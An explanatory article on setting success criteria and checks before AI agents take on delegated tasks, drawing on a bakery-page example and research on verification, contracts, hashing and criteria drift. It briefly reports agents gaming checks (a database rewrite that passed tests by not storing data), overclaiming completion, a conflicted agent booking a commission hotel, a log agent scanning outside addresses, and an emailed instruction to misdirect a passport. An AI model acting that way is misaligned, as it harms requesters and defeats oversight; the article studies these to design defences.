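# Fixing success criteria before an AI agent starts a delegated task

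## What it means for an agent to finish a task

An AI agent is a computer system, built around a language model, that carries out a task over many steps on someone's behalf. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes agents as systems that pursue goals, which users often state in ordinary language, with tools such as a web browser, a memory or control of a computer. People give them work that would otherwise go to an employee or a contractor, such as repairing software, compiling research or building websites. When an agent reports that it is done, someone has to decide whether that is true and by what standard. The person who asked for the work can write the standard down before the agent starts, wait and judge the finished result, or leave the verdict to someone independent. These methods can lead to different verdicts on the same work.

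### Delegated tasks

The survey *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes delegation as a sequence in which a requester states the job, the agent acts on files, applications and records, and someone checks the result against the request. It defines a task to include the objective, constraints, resources, permissions and conditions for valid completion. Requesters seldom write these conditions down, however. In *Software Delegation Contracts*, Schmalbach (2026) observes that the terms of most coding work stay implicit, scattered across a prompt, file permissions and the code reviewer's habits.

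The requester may be a person, an organisation or another agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines an agent's user as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI, so a chatbot that consults a specialised medical agent is that agent's user. The company that supplies the agent is its provider and the requester's legal counterparty.

Some delegated work has no end point. Xu and colleagues distinguish jobs that end on delivery, such as a tested software patch, from responsibilities that stay open while other people approve the work or new events arrive. An agent can finish building a shop's ordering page, but if it answers the shop's email every day, it can only keep up with the messages received so far.

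It is harder to determine when an agent has finished a task than when a fixed program has. A payroll program runs the steps its programmer wrote, in order, and has finished when it completes the last one without an error. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from fixed scripts by their feedback loop, in which an agent observes, acts, sees what happened and revises its next step. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, gives the example of a user who types only "fix the failing tests". The agent may run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, edit them and run the tests again. It has to interpret the request and then choose these steps itself.

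An agent can fail at a task without any error message. In *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026) asked agents running on seven models to copy a file to a named storage site and confirm that it had arrived. Some models supplied the site's everyday name where the service needed an internal identifier. The service accepted the call and its health signals showed no problem, but the file never reached the site. A run without errors is fair evidence that a script did its job, because the programmer settled the steps in advance, but it is much weaker evidence that an agent did.

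The agent doing a task also decides when to stop. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a guide for Claude Code users, an ordinary exchange ends when Claude judges that it has completed the task or needs more context. The user then checks the work by hand. A completion claim is the agent's statement that the task is done. It is an overclaim if the record of the agent's work contradicts it.

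### The bakery page

Suppose a bakery owner is tired of taking cake orders by telephone. She asks an agent to build a web page that takes them, and she has three things in mind:

- An order placed on the page reaches her inbox.
- The page refuses pickup dates less than two days away.
- The page suits the shop.

Each of these is a success criterion, a statement of what must be true for the task to count as done. A check is the procedure that applies a criterion to a result. The first two have obvious checks: placing a test order and looking in the inbox, and requesting a cake for tomorrow to see whether the page rejects the order. The third is a matter of taste. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) calls this property of a task subjectivity. Its example is a request for a compelling logo, which typically needs a human to supply the standard through rounds of feedback,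 whereas an objective task can be governed by strict pass-or-fail terms. *DelegateEval* (2026) likewise begins its evaluation design by separating necessary conditions from general preferences.

The testable criteria still leave some questions open. A customer who orders on Monday at six in the evening for Wednesday at nine in the morning is ordering two calendar days ahead but only 39 hours ahead, and the owner may not know whether the page should refuse the order until someone asks her. The inbox criterion also has a gap, because the page can show a thank-you message while the email is still in a queue. Orzechowski and colleagues handle this kind of gap by attaching a deadline to the condition, and they allow a third verdict, "not determined", when there is too little evidence to decide.

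Matters of taste can be made partly testable. An engineer at Anthropic who had agents design web pages found "is this design beautiful?" hard to answer consistently, and replaced the question with grading criteria. One criterion marked down unmodified stock components and purple gradients over white cards. The bakery owner could similarly ask for photographs of her own cakes and no stock template, though a page could meet both requirements and still not suit the shop.

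### When the criteria are fixed, and who judges

Arguments about whether an agent has finished a task tend to confuse when the criteria are fixed (before, during or after the work) with who decides whether the task is finished. The two vary independently, as the bakery page shows. A second AI model that took no part in the work counts here as a third party.

| Who judges | Criteria fixed before the work | Criteria settled during the work | Criteria settled after the work |
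| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent | It tests the page against the owner's written list and reports a pass | It decides halfway through that "two days" means 48 hours, and tests for that | It presents whatever it built as what she asked for |
| An automatic check | A script written in advance places a test order and looks for the email | A script runs tests that the agent adds as it builds each part | A script written for the finished page tries its buttons |
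| The requester | The owner tries the page against her list | She watches the drafts and sends corrections | She looks at the page and decides whether she wants it |
| A third party | A reviewer scores the page against her list | A reviewer agrees a standard with the agent before each part | A mediator hears both sides once they disagree |

The case for fixing success criteria first is about when to set them. It leaves open who or what judges the result, although its supporters usually want a check that a machine can run. Tomašev and colleagues hold a strong version, "contract-first decomposition", in which nobody delegates a piece of work until its outcome can be verified precisely.

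The case for relying on the requester's own judgement corresponds to the third row of the table, and its strong form to the right-hand cell of that row. People often learn what they want by looking at results, so their criteria change as they go, which researchers call criteria drift. A milder form of the case corresponds to the middle column. Claude Code, for instance, lets a user interrupt and redirect the agent at any point without starting again.

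An independent judge belongs in the bottom row, or in the second row if the agent has no control over the check. This position doesn't specify when to set the criteria, so it combines easily with the first. Claude Code's /goal command combines them. The user states a completion condition, and after each turn a separate model decides whether it holds. Anthropic says the purpose is to have a fresh model decide whether the work is complete, instead of the model doing the work. OpenAI similarly advises users of its coding agent, Codex, to name one objective and one stopping condition at the outset.

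Some arrangements fit more than one category. The Anthropic engineer also built a system in which a working agent and an evaluating agent negotiated what "done" meant for each chunk of an application before any code for that chunk existed. The criteria were therefore set before work on each chunk began, but while work on the application as a whole was under way.

The judge's verdict also depends on what evidence the judge can see. The evaluator behind /goal reads the conversation but runs no commands, so it relies on what the agent has shown there. Orzechowski and colleagues compare five ways of accepting a completion claim, ordered by the evidence each one uses. For the bakery, these would be roughly as follows: the owner could take the agent's word, accept the page if no error alarm went off, have a model read the transcript (the record of the agent's messages and tool calls), check her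 inbox once when the agent reports, or keep checking it until a deadline passes.

The three positions disagree only about certain results. Suppose the owner wrote down her first two criteria but left out the third. The page meets the two she wrote down, but she thinks it looks like a bank's. The agent has finished according to the conditions fixed in advance, but not according to her own judgement. An independent judge could decide either way, depending on whether the judge applies her list or tries to work out what she meant by it.

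### Two ways for a check to be wrong

A check makes a false acceptance when it passes a result the requester did not want, and a false rejection when it fails a result the requester would have been right to accept, whether or not they did accept it. If the owner sends back a good cake page because it does not also sell sandwiches, which she never mentioned, the page is not defective. *DelegateEval* likewise does not count a request that widens the agreed scope as a defect in the original delivery.

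Suppose an agent builds 100 pages, one for each of 100 such requests, and 60 are what the requester wanted. A check passes 95% of those 60 pages and 30% of the other 40.

| | Check accepts | Check rejects | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wanted | 57 | 3 | 60 |
| Not wanted | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 69 | 31 | 100 |

The check accepts 69 pages, of which 12 (17%) are wrong, and rejects 31, of which 3 were good. That is better than accepting everything, which would leave the requesters with 40 wrong pages. The calculation assumes that there is a fact about which 60 pages are good, which is doubtful when people's criteria drift.

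The 30% and the 17% are easy to confuse. The check accepts 30% of bad pages, and 17% of the pages it accepts are bad. An owner looking at an accepted page cares about the second figure, which depends on the agent as well as the check. If *g* is the share of results that are good, *a* is the share of good results that pass and *b* is the share of bad results that pass, then the share of accepted results that are wrong is *b*(1 − *g*) / (*ag* + *b*(1 − *g*)). With an agent that gets 90 pages in 100 right, about 3% of the pages this check accepts are wrong. If the agent gets only 20 right, the check accepts 19 good pages and 24 bad ones, so more than half of the accepted pages are wrong.

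Retrying rejected work does not fix false acceptances. If every attempt has the same odds, each request eventually ends in an accepted page, but 17% of those pages are still wrong. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of agents rebuilding old software, also notes that false acceptances can limit the accuracy that repeated attempts reach. The problem is worse when the agent cannot do the task. If it makes five bad attempts and each has a 30% chance of passing, there is an 83% chance that at least one is accepted.

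The figures are invented but close to measured ones. When Orzechowski and colleagues ran the file-copying task 56 times without adding a fault or holding back the agents' reports, the file met the condition by the deadline 33 times, or 59%. The 95% assumed for the check is generous. *VeriCUA* (2026) tested checks on agents that operate phones and computers. On two of its three sets of tasks, AndroidWorld for phones and OSWorld for desktop computers, the checks passed between 8% and 28% of bad results and only 70% to 88% of good ones. One of them, a vision-language model judging desktop tasks, passed 75% of the good results and 28% of the bad. At those rates, the check in the bakery example still accepts 11 wrong pages but rejects 15 good ones instead of 3.

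Some checks more often reject correct work, while others more often accept incorrect work. In *Veritas* (2026), AI-generated checks for agent tasks erred mainly by rejecting correct work, while the benchmarks' official checks tended to accept incorrect work. An audit in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* found 28 defects in one set of checks, of which 24 caused false rejections and 2 caused false acceptances. By contrast, *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports false-positive rates consistently above 20% for several benchmarks' own checks. Those rates were measured against another automatic verifier built for the study, so their accuracy depends on how accurate that verifier is.

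Wrongly accepting work and wrongly rejecting it harm different people. If the owner accepts a page that loses orders, a customer arrives to collect a birthday cake that nobody baked. The owner loses the sale and probably the customer, and she learns of the fault only after she has stopped checking. The provider bears none of that loss unless a contract or refund policy requires it to compensate her. If she rejects a page that works, the provider is affected first, because its agent has to redo finished work. The provider covers the expense if she pays per accepted page, but if she pays for the agent's running time, she pays twice and waits longer.

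Factory inspectors named the two errors after the people who suffer them. *Acceptance Sampling*, a teaching chapter on quality control, calls the chance of rejecting a good batch the producer's risk and the chance of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk. In its example, a batch with 1% defective items is good and one with 8% is bad. If the buyer inspects 36 items and tolerates one defect, the producer's risk is 5% and the consumer's risk is 21%. Inspecting 49 items with the same tolerance cuts the consumer's risk to about 10% but raises the producer's to 9%. To lower the consumer's risk to 4% while keeping the producer's at 5%, the buyer has to inspect 82 items and tolerate two defects. A stricter check shifts risk from the buyer to the seller, and protecting both requires more inspection, which also costs money.

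How much to inspect a result depends partly on whether it can be undone. Tomašev and colleagues ask for tighter control over irreversible acts, such as deleting a database or sending an email, than over reversible ones, such as drafting the email. Publishing the bakery page is only partly reversible, because the owner can take a faulty page down at any time but cannot recover the orders that went missing in the week before she noticed.

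## The case for fixing the conditions before work starts

Before an agent starts, there is no result yet, so nobody can shape the conditions to fit it. If the bakery owner writes that the page must refuse pickup times less than 48 hours away, the agent cannot report afterwards that it took "two days" to mean two calendar days, and she cannot send the page back for failing to require three days. The agent also learns what to build, and its provider can turn the job down before anyone has paid for it.

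Software developers have taken up the practice quickly. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026) reports specification files in more than 73,000 public GitHub repositories, almost all first added in 2025 or later. Such a file describes a program's intended behaviour, usually in ordinary text, and a coding agent reads it before writing the program. Colleagues and later agents can read the file too, whereas a request typed into a chat is lost when the session ends. Writing specifications used to take enough work that most projects skipped them, but a developer can now draft one in minutes with the agent's help.

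### Splitting a task until every part has a check

Tomašev and colleagues, who published their framework for delegation in February 2026, make this good practice a precondition. Under contract-first decomposition, a requester delegates only work whose result someone can verify precisely. In their framework, verification closes the task, releases payment, adds to the agent's reputation and helps establish who is liable if something goes wrong. If nobody can verify the result, all of that stays unsettled, and it is better to find this out before the work starts. So if a piece of work is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the requester keeps splitting it until an available check, such as a formal proof or an automated test, can verify each piece.

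Fixing success criteria in advance matters most when agents delegate to other agents. Suppose agent A delegates a task to B, which delegates part of it to C. A has no agreement with C and may be unable to observe it, so B checks C's part and sends A a signed statement that it passed. A can learn little from that statement unless it knows what C's part had to satisfy. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that current agents comply with any request that breaks no safety rule, so a small misunderstanding near the top of a chain can pass unquestioned to every agent below. They propose that, before assigning work, the requester state what evidence it will accept, and that any agent unable to produce that evidence decline the task.

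The first part of the bakery owner's request is easy to split into conditions that a script can test. "Orders reach my inbox" becomes three: the form rejects an order with no name, telephone number or pickup time; a complete order creates exactly one record; and an email with that record's details arrives within five minutes. Once she has chosen 48 hours, the notice rule is a single condition, which the script can test with pickup times 47, 48 and 49 hours ahead. "Suits the shop" becomes four more conditions: photographs of her own cakes, the two colours of her shop sign, no stock template, and text that customers can read on a phone.

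When a task is split into parts, every part can pass its check even though the whole fails. The form might save pickup times in universal time, as many programs do, and the email might copy them unchanged. In a British summer, a cake due at nine would then appear in the owner's inbox as due at eight. Both checks would pass, because the form stored the right moment and the email matched the record. Following one order from the customer's click to the owner's inbox would expose the mistake, but that is a check on the whole task. Adding checks also increases the chance of rejecting good work. If each of the eight checks passes 95% of the pages that satisfy its condition, and their errors are independent, a page that satisfies all eight conditions passes every check only 66% of the time.

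Splitting doesn't work at all for taste. The owner could add conditions about fonts and spacing, but she is judging the page as a whole, and no list of conditions can capture that judgment. Tomašev and colleagues let the requester reserve some pieces for a human, so the owner could approve the design herself and delegate the rest. The rule still holds in that case, but only because it no longer covers the hardest criterion.

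Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that people can disagree about subjective work even when they score it against a precise rubric, and that some errors become apparent long after the requester has marked a task complete. They propose a dispute procedure for both problems. They also exempt short, predictable tasks with little at stake, because negotiating, drafting and verifying can take more effort than the task is worth. If the owner wants Monday's opening hours corrected, she can check the page faster than anyone can write a test for it. The framework is a design that has not been tested experimentally, so it gives no estimate of where the exemption should begin.

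### Proof before every action

Checking the finished result is too late for some conditions. If an agent has emailed a passport to a fraudster, failing the task afterwards does not undo the disclosure. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) therefore has the parties agree in advance on clauses that must hold at every moment and a goal that completes the contract when achieved. Before each action, the agent must prove that the action will keep the clauses true.

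In their example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa within 30 days. The contract has three clauses:

- The agent commits no more than €2,000, including fees.
- The passport goes only to the designated consulate.
- Every hotel the agent books has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

No formula can say how good a hotel is, so the parties appoint an "expert" when they sign. Here it is an AI model with a fixed prompt, and its recorded rating counts as the truth. The goal does have a formula. If *x* is the record of the task, and each booking in it consists of a hotel *h*, a night *n* and an amount *m*, then

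*Goal*(*x*) ⇔ (∀*n* ∈ {1, 2, 3} ∃*h*, *m*: (*h*, *n*, *m*) ∈ *x*.booked) ∧ *x*.visa = granted.

In words, the agent has booked a hotel for each of the three nights and the consulate has granted the visa.

The agency's agent runs inside the Airlock, a sealed software environment that holds the passport and a €300 fee from the family. The agent can reach the outside world only through the tools listed in the contract. Each use of a tool goes as follows:

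1. The agent proposes an action, such as booking Hotel Aurora for the first night at up to €900, and attaches a proof.
2. The Airlock works out what the proof has to establish, using the clauses, a model of everything the tool might do, and what the agent can see.
3. A small proof-checking program examines the proof.
4. If the proof is valid, the Airlock carries out the action and returns the result. Otherwise nothing happens, and the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

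For the second step, let *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′) mean that the tool, given input *i* in state *s*, may bring about state *s*′ during or after the action, and let *C*(*s*′) mean that the clauses hold in *s*′. The agent has to prove that *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′) implies *C*(*s*′) for every *s*′ and every permitted starting state *s* that fits what it can see. It must also prove that the model allows at least one *s*′, because an action that the model does not describe would otherwise satisfy the formula trivially.

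For Hotel Aurora, this is simple arithmetic. The expert has rated it 8, and committing €900 keeps the total under €2,000. A later proposal to spend another €1,200 would have no valid proof, because the total could reach €2,100. The parties don't need to set a limit for each hotel, and the agent can divide the budget in any way.

Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate the system with an agent that has a conflict of interest. The agent first tries to book Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission, but the Airlock rejects the booking because the hotel has no rating yet. The expert then rates the hotel 5, and asking again returns the same rating. Later, the agent receives an email with instructions to send the passport to an unfamiliar address. The Airlock rejects that too, because the address is not the consulate's. The Airlock can't detect the commission or the trick, but it doesn't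 need to, because neither action has a valid proof.

The contract ends in either payment or a refund. Once the hotels are booked and the visa has arrived, the agent can prove that the goal has been met, and the Airlock pays the agency without asking the family. If the agent claims the fee while the visa is still pending, it cannot prove this and gets nothing. If the consulate refuses the visa or the 30 days run out, the Airlock closes the contract and refunds the €300.

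Ciliberto and colleagues proved that the clauses hold from start to finish whatever the agent tries, and put the proofs into Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. The guarantee depends on the proof checker and the Airlock working as designed, and on the tool models covering everything the tools can do. It also covers only what the parties wrote. As with the bakery's time-zone problem, an agent can satisfy every clause and still deliver a useless trip if the contract asks for a flight and a hotel but never says that both must be for the same city and the same days.

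The records can also fail to match the facts. A hotel can word its description to win a high rating from the expert. A confirmation shows that the hotel accepted a booking, but a room may still not be free on the night. An agent that cannot find a proof in time cannot act, even if the action is safe. Ciliberto and colleagues have not measured how often this would happen or how much work such contracts would take to write. The bakery owner could appoint an expert to decide whether the page suits the shop. That would settle in advance whose verdict counts, but she might still disagree with it.

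### Making the commitment hold

Fixing a condition in advance achieves little if the agent can edit the test, or if the owner can later claim that the test was always different. A coding agent usually has permission to change a project's files, which may include the tests. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) distinguishes instructions that a model may ignore, which it calls "enforcement by persuasion", from mechanisms that the agent cannot bypass. The workflow it examines relies almost entirely on persuasion, except that its reviewing agent has tools that can read files but not change them.

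Orzechowski and colleagues had an operator fix the condition and the deadline before the agent received the task. The checking program ran outside the agent's session, so the agent could neither alter the check nor see its results. If the file arrived late, the first attempt stayed on record as a failure, even when a later attempt succeeded. *SlowLab* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents on a year of experiments they cannot undo, blocked the run from starting unless 167 files exactly matched their recorded versions.

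Locks of this kind rely on a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. The widely used SHA-256 function turns a file of any length into 64 characters. Changing the word "hello" to "Hello" changes the first eight characters of its hash from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3. Nobody has published a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a matching hash is strong evidence that a file has not changed. The hash doesn't reveal the contents, so a requester can publish it while keeping the file secret.

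This lets the owner use a hidden test, one the agent cannot see while it works, without asking the provider to trust that she won't change it later:

1. She writes the test in a file and adds a long random string, called a salt.
2. She computes the file's hash, sends it to the provider before work starts, and has an outside service sign it with the date and time.
3. The agent builds the page without access to the file.
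4. She runs the test and hands over the file, including the salt.
5. The provider computes the hash again. If it matches the one she sent, and the signed date falls before the work began, she has not changed the test.

*Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, uses the same commit-and-reveal method, with a 32-byte salt, to stop agents from copying one another's predictions. The salt matters because short texts are easy to guess. Without it, if the owner's file said only "48 hours" or "two calendar days", anyone could hash both phrases and see which one matched.

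A signed date can come from a timestamping authority, which signs a hash together with the time under the internet standard RFC 3161. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?* (2026) publishes such a receipt for its research plan, with instructions for checking both the hash and the receipt without the researchers' help. Dates are less convincing when they come from the researchers' own records. *LuthorSQL* (2026) hashes its test plans but acknowledges that its times come from such records and that the researchers first saved one plan together with its results. For private AI benchmarks, *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) proposes independent servers that record when a commitment arrives and sign a receipt, without seeing the hidden questions.

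A lock protects only the files it includes. The lock in *SlowLab* left out the preregistration documents, and the researchers recorded those documents' hashes afterwards. A matching hash also doesn't show that a test was good or that it was the only one. A requester could commit to several tests and reveal only the one that gave the result she wanted. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) guards against a similar trick in audits of AI research agents by counting every audit that starts, including abandoned ones, against an error allowance set beforehand. A bakery page hardly needs any of this. If the owner doesn't need to keep her list secret from the agent, she can email it to the provider before work starts, so that both have a dated copy.

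### What written conditions change in practice

In a pilot from June 2026, Schmalbach gave agents the same coding tasks either as an ordinary request or under an explicit contract. The ten tasks concerned a small web program of about 600 lines with planted bugs and gaps. There were two tasks of each kind: repairing failing tests, fixing faulty validation, writing missing tests, tidying code and correcting documentation. The ordinary request read like a bug report from a competent colleague. The contract gave the same information under headings for the objective, the files and commands the agent could use, the expected tests and the acceptance criteria, and added a list of evidence to report. Schmalbach ran 30 matched pairs using two Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.6 and the weaker Haiku 4.5. Four further runs used a contract with a fixed template for the evidence, for a total of 64.

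Hidden checks decided whether the work was correct. When the task was to write missing tests, for instance, the checking program deliberately broke the code and required the new tests to fail. All 64 runs passed, and no agent changed a file it should have left alone. Contracts could not improve correctness because the runs without them already passed.

The reports changed much more. Three AI reviewers scored each piece of work without knowing which instructions the agent had received.

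| Measure | Ordinary request | Explicit contract |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sufficiency of evidence (1 to 5) | 3.90 | 4.73 |
| Ambiguity (1 to 5, lower is better) | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Keeping to the scope of the task (1 to 5) | 5.00 | 4.87 |
| Reports giving reasons for each changed file | 7% | 93% |
| Reports stating known limitations | 0% | 80% |
| Tokens per run | 20,087 | 22,690 |
| Seconds per run | 32.7 | 45.2 |

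The evidence score rose in 22 of the 30 pairs and fell in none. It rose by 1.00 for Haiku and 0.75 for Sonnet, which already wrote fuller reports unprompted. Runs with the contract used 13% more tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and took 38% longer, an increase of about 12 seconds per run. Reviewers' decisions to accept or reject the work hardly changed. The small fall in the scope score came from four pairs, apparently because some reviewers thought the extra tests went beyond the request. No agent listed remaining risks under either the ordinary request or the standard contract, but all four did when the template had a section for them.

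The improvement in evidence is partly built into the design, since the contract listed the evidence to report and the reviewers then scored the reports for evidence. The hidden checks were the same in both conditions, so the pilot compares two ways of describing a task to an agent and does little to show whether criteria work better when set early than when set late. Schmalbach was the sole author and used one toy program with easy tasks. The reviewers were all copies of Sonnet 4.6, one of the two models tested, and an AI assistant from the same Claude family ran the study and drafted the paper.

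Written conditions made more difference on tasks that agents often fail. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, Necula (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 a set of 30 questions about European statistics, three times each. The scoring program required a particular label for the countries in a ranking and a particular format for units, but the first version of the instructions mentioned neither. With notes on the data and up to three tries with error messages, the model scored 48 out of 90 (53.3%). When the instructions also stated both requirements, it scored 69 (76.7%). When Necula rescored the first answers to accept any country label, the score rose to 74.4%, so nearly all the gain came from format. The comparison covers one model and two separate experiments, the first run on 1 September 2026 and the second completed the next day.

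In Orzechowski and colleagues' file-copying task, agents missed the condition in 23 of 56 runs. They missed it in 8 of 56 when the prompt also stated the target, the condition and the deadline, and told them to keep checking until they succeeded or ran out of time. Some models had been getting the target wrong, so stating it may account for much of the improvement.

Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecFirst*, used much harder tasks. Agents had to rebuild 200 programs from their documentation and a working copy whose code they could not read. Even the best models of the time, such as GPT-5.5, fully solved fewer than 1% of them. In one attempt, an agent running on GPT-5.5 read the names of six groups of functions at its fourth step, never mentioned them again and failed 126 tests as a result. Chen and colleagues had one agent explore each program and write a specification before another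 agent wrote the code. Across four models, this raised test pass rates by 6.9% to 21.3%. However, the requester did not write these specifications, and the first agent's extra exploration may explain some of the gain.

*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) separates the effect of a specification from that of extra computation. Five comparison systems had the same amount of computation but no task-specific specification, and all five did worse than the system that had one. Using a specification from a different task gave worse results than using none. A bakery owner who writes down the wrong conditions may therefore end up with a worse page than if she had written none.

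## The case for letting the requester judge the result

The bakery owner can specify that orders must reach her inbox because she already knows how she handles orders. But she has never had an ordering page, so she may not know that she dislikes grey buttons and small print until an agent builds a page with them. People who write criteria before seeing an attempt are guessing, and an agent can meet their criteria exactly and still build the wrong page. On this view, the owner should look at the page and judge it, and her verdict should count even where it differs from her list. She can still write the list first and correct it once she has seen a page.

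### Criteria that change when people see results

The best-known evidence comes from people grading the output of language models. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) gave nine practitioners who had built products on language models a tool called EvalGen, which helps people write automatic checks. The participants had up to 40 minutes to produce a set of checks for the outputs of an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model had been instructed to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and describe them in a sentence without hashtags. As the participants marked outputs as good or bad, the tool drafted checks and kept those that agreed best with their marks.

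Five of the nine participants changed their criteria as they graded. They added criteria when they met a kind of bad output they had not imagined, and they reinterpreted existing ones. Two participants, for instance, had required every extracted name to be a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they required only most of the names to be proper nouns. Another noticed that the model sometimes wrote "Nike" where the tweet had "#Nike", and was no longer sure what the rule against hashtags meant. This participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

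Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift and explained that people need criteria to grade outputs but work out their criteria by grading. Two participants graded some outputs before choosing any criteria and found that this helped, but people who started this way still refined their criteria later. The researchers don't expect more time to solve the problem, because the criteria depended on the particular outputs, and a new model or prompt would produce different outputs. They compare the participants to teachers who revise a marking scheme as they see more of their students' mistakes.

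This was a small study of one short task whose results had no lasting consequences for anyone. The change from "all" to "most" may also mean that the participants lowered their standard to what the model could manage.

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, studied this more directly, using model outputs from August 2024. They recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used such services. Each participant read a request, such as one for advice on a breakfast cereal, and spent about ten minutes writing criteria for a good answer. Participants then read three models' answers and spent another fifteen minutes revising and adding to their criteria. The researchers also ran five language models through the same steps.

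The experts knew much of what they wanted from the start. Dietitians set limits on sugar and minimum amounts of fibre and protein before reading any answers. After reading the answers, they added criteria that corrected mistakes. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling because an answer had recommended them. They also began to care about presentation. The dietitians wrote no criteria about understandable wording beforehand and an average of 4.2 afterwards.

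But many of the later criteria, from both people and models, described features the answers already had, such as bulleted lists and an encouraging tone. Szymanski and colleagues therefore ask whether the participants were learning what they wanted or overfitting, which in machine learning means fitting a model so closely to its examples that it does badly on new ones. They did not test which criteria led to better judgements. They advise having experts write criteria before seeing any output and, if there is money for it, bringing them back afterwards to look for errors and omissions.

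Showing the requester a different draft is one way to tell whether she has learned what she needs or was only swayed by the first draft. Suppose the first draft of the bakery page has no field for the message on the cake, and the owner adds one to her list. She would want that field on any version of the page, so she has learned something. If she starts to insist on a rotating banner because the first draft had one, a second draft without it might change her mind again.

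People who build agents report learning from failures in the same way. In *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents* (2026), one practitioner describes reviewing an agent's failures and adding a requirement that it avoid unfounded confidence, which delayed the release. Another recalls a log-analysis agent that began writing scripts to scan outside internet addresses.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) sampled 100 real sessions between users and coding agents for *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*. In 56% of them, the opening instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. Some of these users may have known what they wanted and not said it, so the omissions don't show that they changed their minds. Annotators also judged that an agent could have inferred 52% of the useful later requirements before the user stated them, but some of the clues were errors and results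 from the agent's own work, which weren't available at the outset.

Judging afterwards also has a reliability problem. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University score research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. The team secretly included one idea in both rounds. Its average score rose by 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 10, which could easily be chance. Individual scores varied so much that only a change of more than about 4.4 points would be good evidence that a particular researcher had changed their mind about the idea. The weight that the researchers gave to qualities such as originality and feasibility stayed stable. If the bakery owner is like them, her verdict on a page depends partly on the day she looks at it, but her priorities are stable enough to write down in advance.

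### Why written objectives have gaps

The theoretical argument for letting the requester judge the result comes from the economics of contracts and is older than AI agents. An ideal contract would specify what each party must do and receive in every possible situation. Economists call this a complete contingent contract, and they have long held that people can almost never write one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply the idea to AI. Their example is a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but neither party means that the seller must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

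Contracts have gaps for several reasons. The parties cannot think of every situation, and working through even the foreseeable ones takes more effort than it is worth. An outsider could not verify some things that matter, such as whether a page suits a shop. The parties may also leave a gap on purpose, because they expect to know more later and would rather renegotiate then, or have a court fill it in. The bakery owner's reason is closest to this last one, since she knows least about the design she wants before she has seen one.

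Human contracts work despite their gaps because shared norms fill them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use an example from earlier work on AI safety, in which a robot earns a reward for every box it carries across a room. If a vase later appears in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward doesn't account for vases. A person paid per box walks around the vase. Her contract doesn't mention vases either, but she knows that she might have to pay for the damage, lose the job or feel ashamed. A general rule against breaking things would not replace her judgement. If the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients and time is short, the vase may not matter, unless it is sacred to the people who need the treatment.

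Adding more written conditions can even make the work worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a result from economics about jobs in which only some of the work can be measured. Teachers paid by their students' test scores put more effort into test preparation and less into creative problem-solving, so a flat salary can be better. Likewise, if the bakery owner requires the page to load within a second, the agent may shrink the photographs of her cakes until they look unappetising.

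Someone still has to decide whatever the contract doesn't cover. Under the economic theory, this should be the party whose decisions on those matters add more to the value of the whole project, which is not always the buyer. The owner is the obvious person to choose how her shop looks, but the provider may be better placed to choose how the page stores its data. Some contracts make payment depend on the buyer's satisfaction, and a buyer can abuse that power by rejecting good work to avoid paying for it.

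The 2018 paper concerned reward functions, the formulas that score an AI system's behaviour in training. Today's agents take instructions in ordinary language and have absorbed many human norms from text, so they would probably spare the vase. But they still miss requirements that any developer would take for granted. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that keeps each value under a name. Nobody had written down that the database must store what its users give it, and the agent's version stopped storing the values. That version was about six times faster, and it passed every correctness test because the test data followed a predictable pattern, which let the program work out each value again when asked for it.

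Krentsel and colleagues describe software development as a loop in which an agent revises a program *P* until an evaluator *E* accepts it:

*E*(*P*, *R*, *M*) = pass.

Here *R* stands for the written requirements, *M* for the assumptions about the conditions in which the program will run, and *I* for what the people responsible for the program want from it. The requirement gap is the difference between *R* and *I*. It can come from an omission, as with the database, or from an ambiguity, as when "prioritise VIP traffic" means one thing to the network team and another to the billing team. It can also arise when two requirements conflict and no one has said which comes first, or when a requirement goes out of date.

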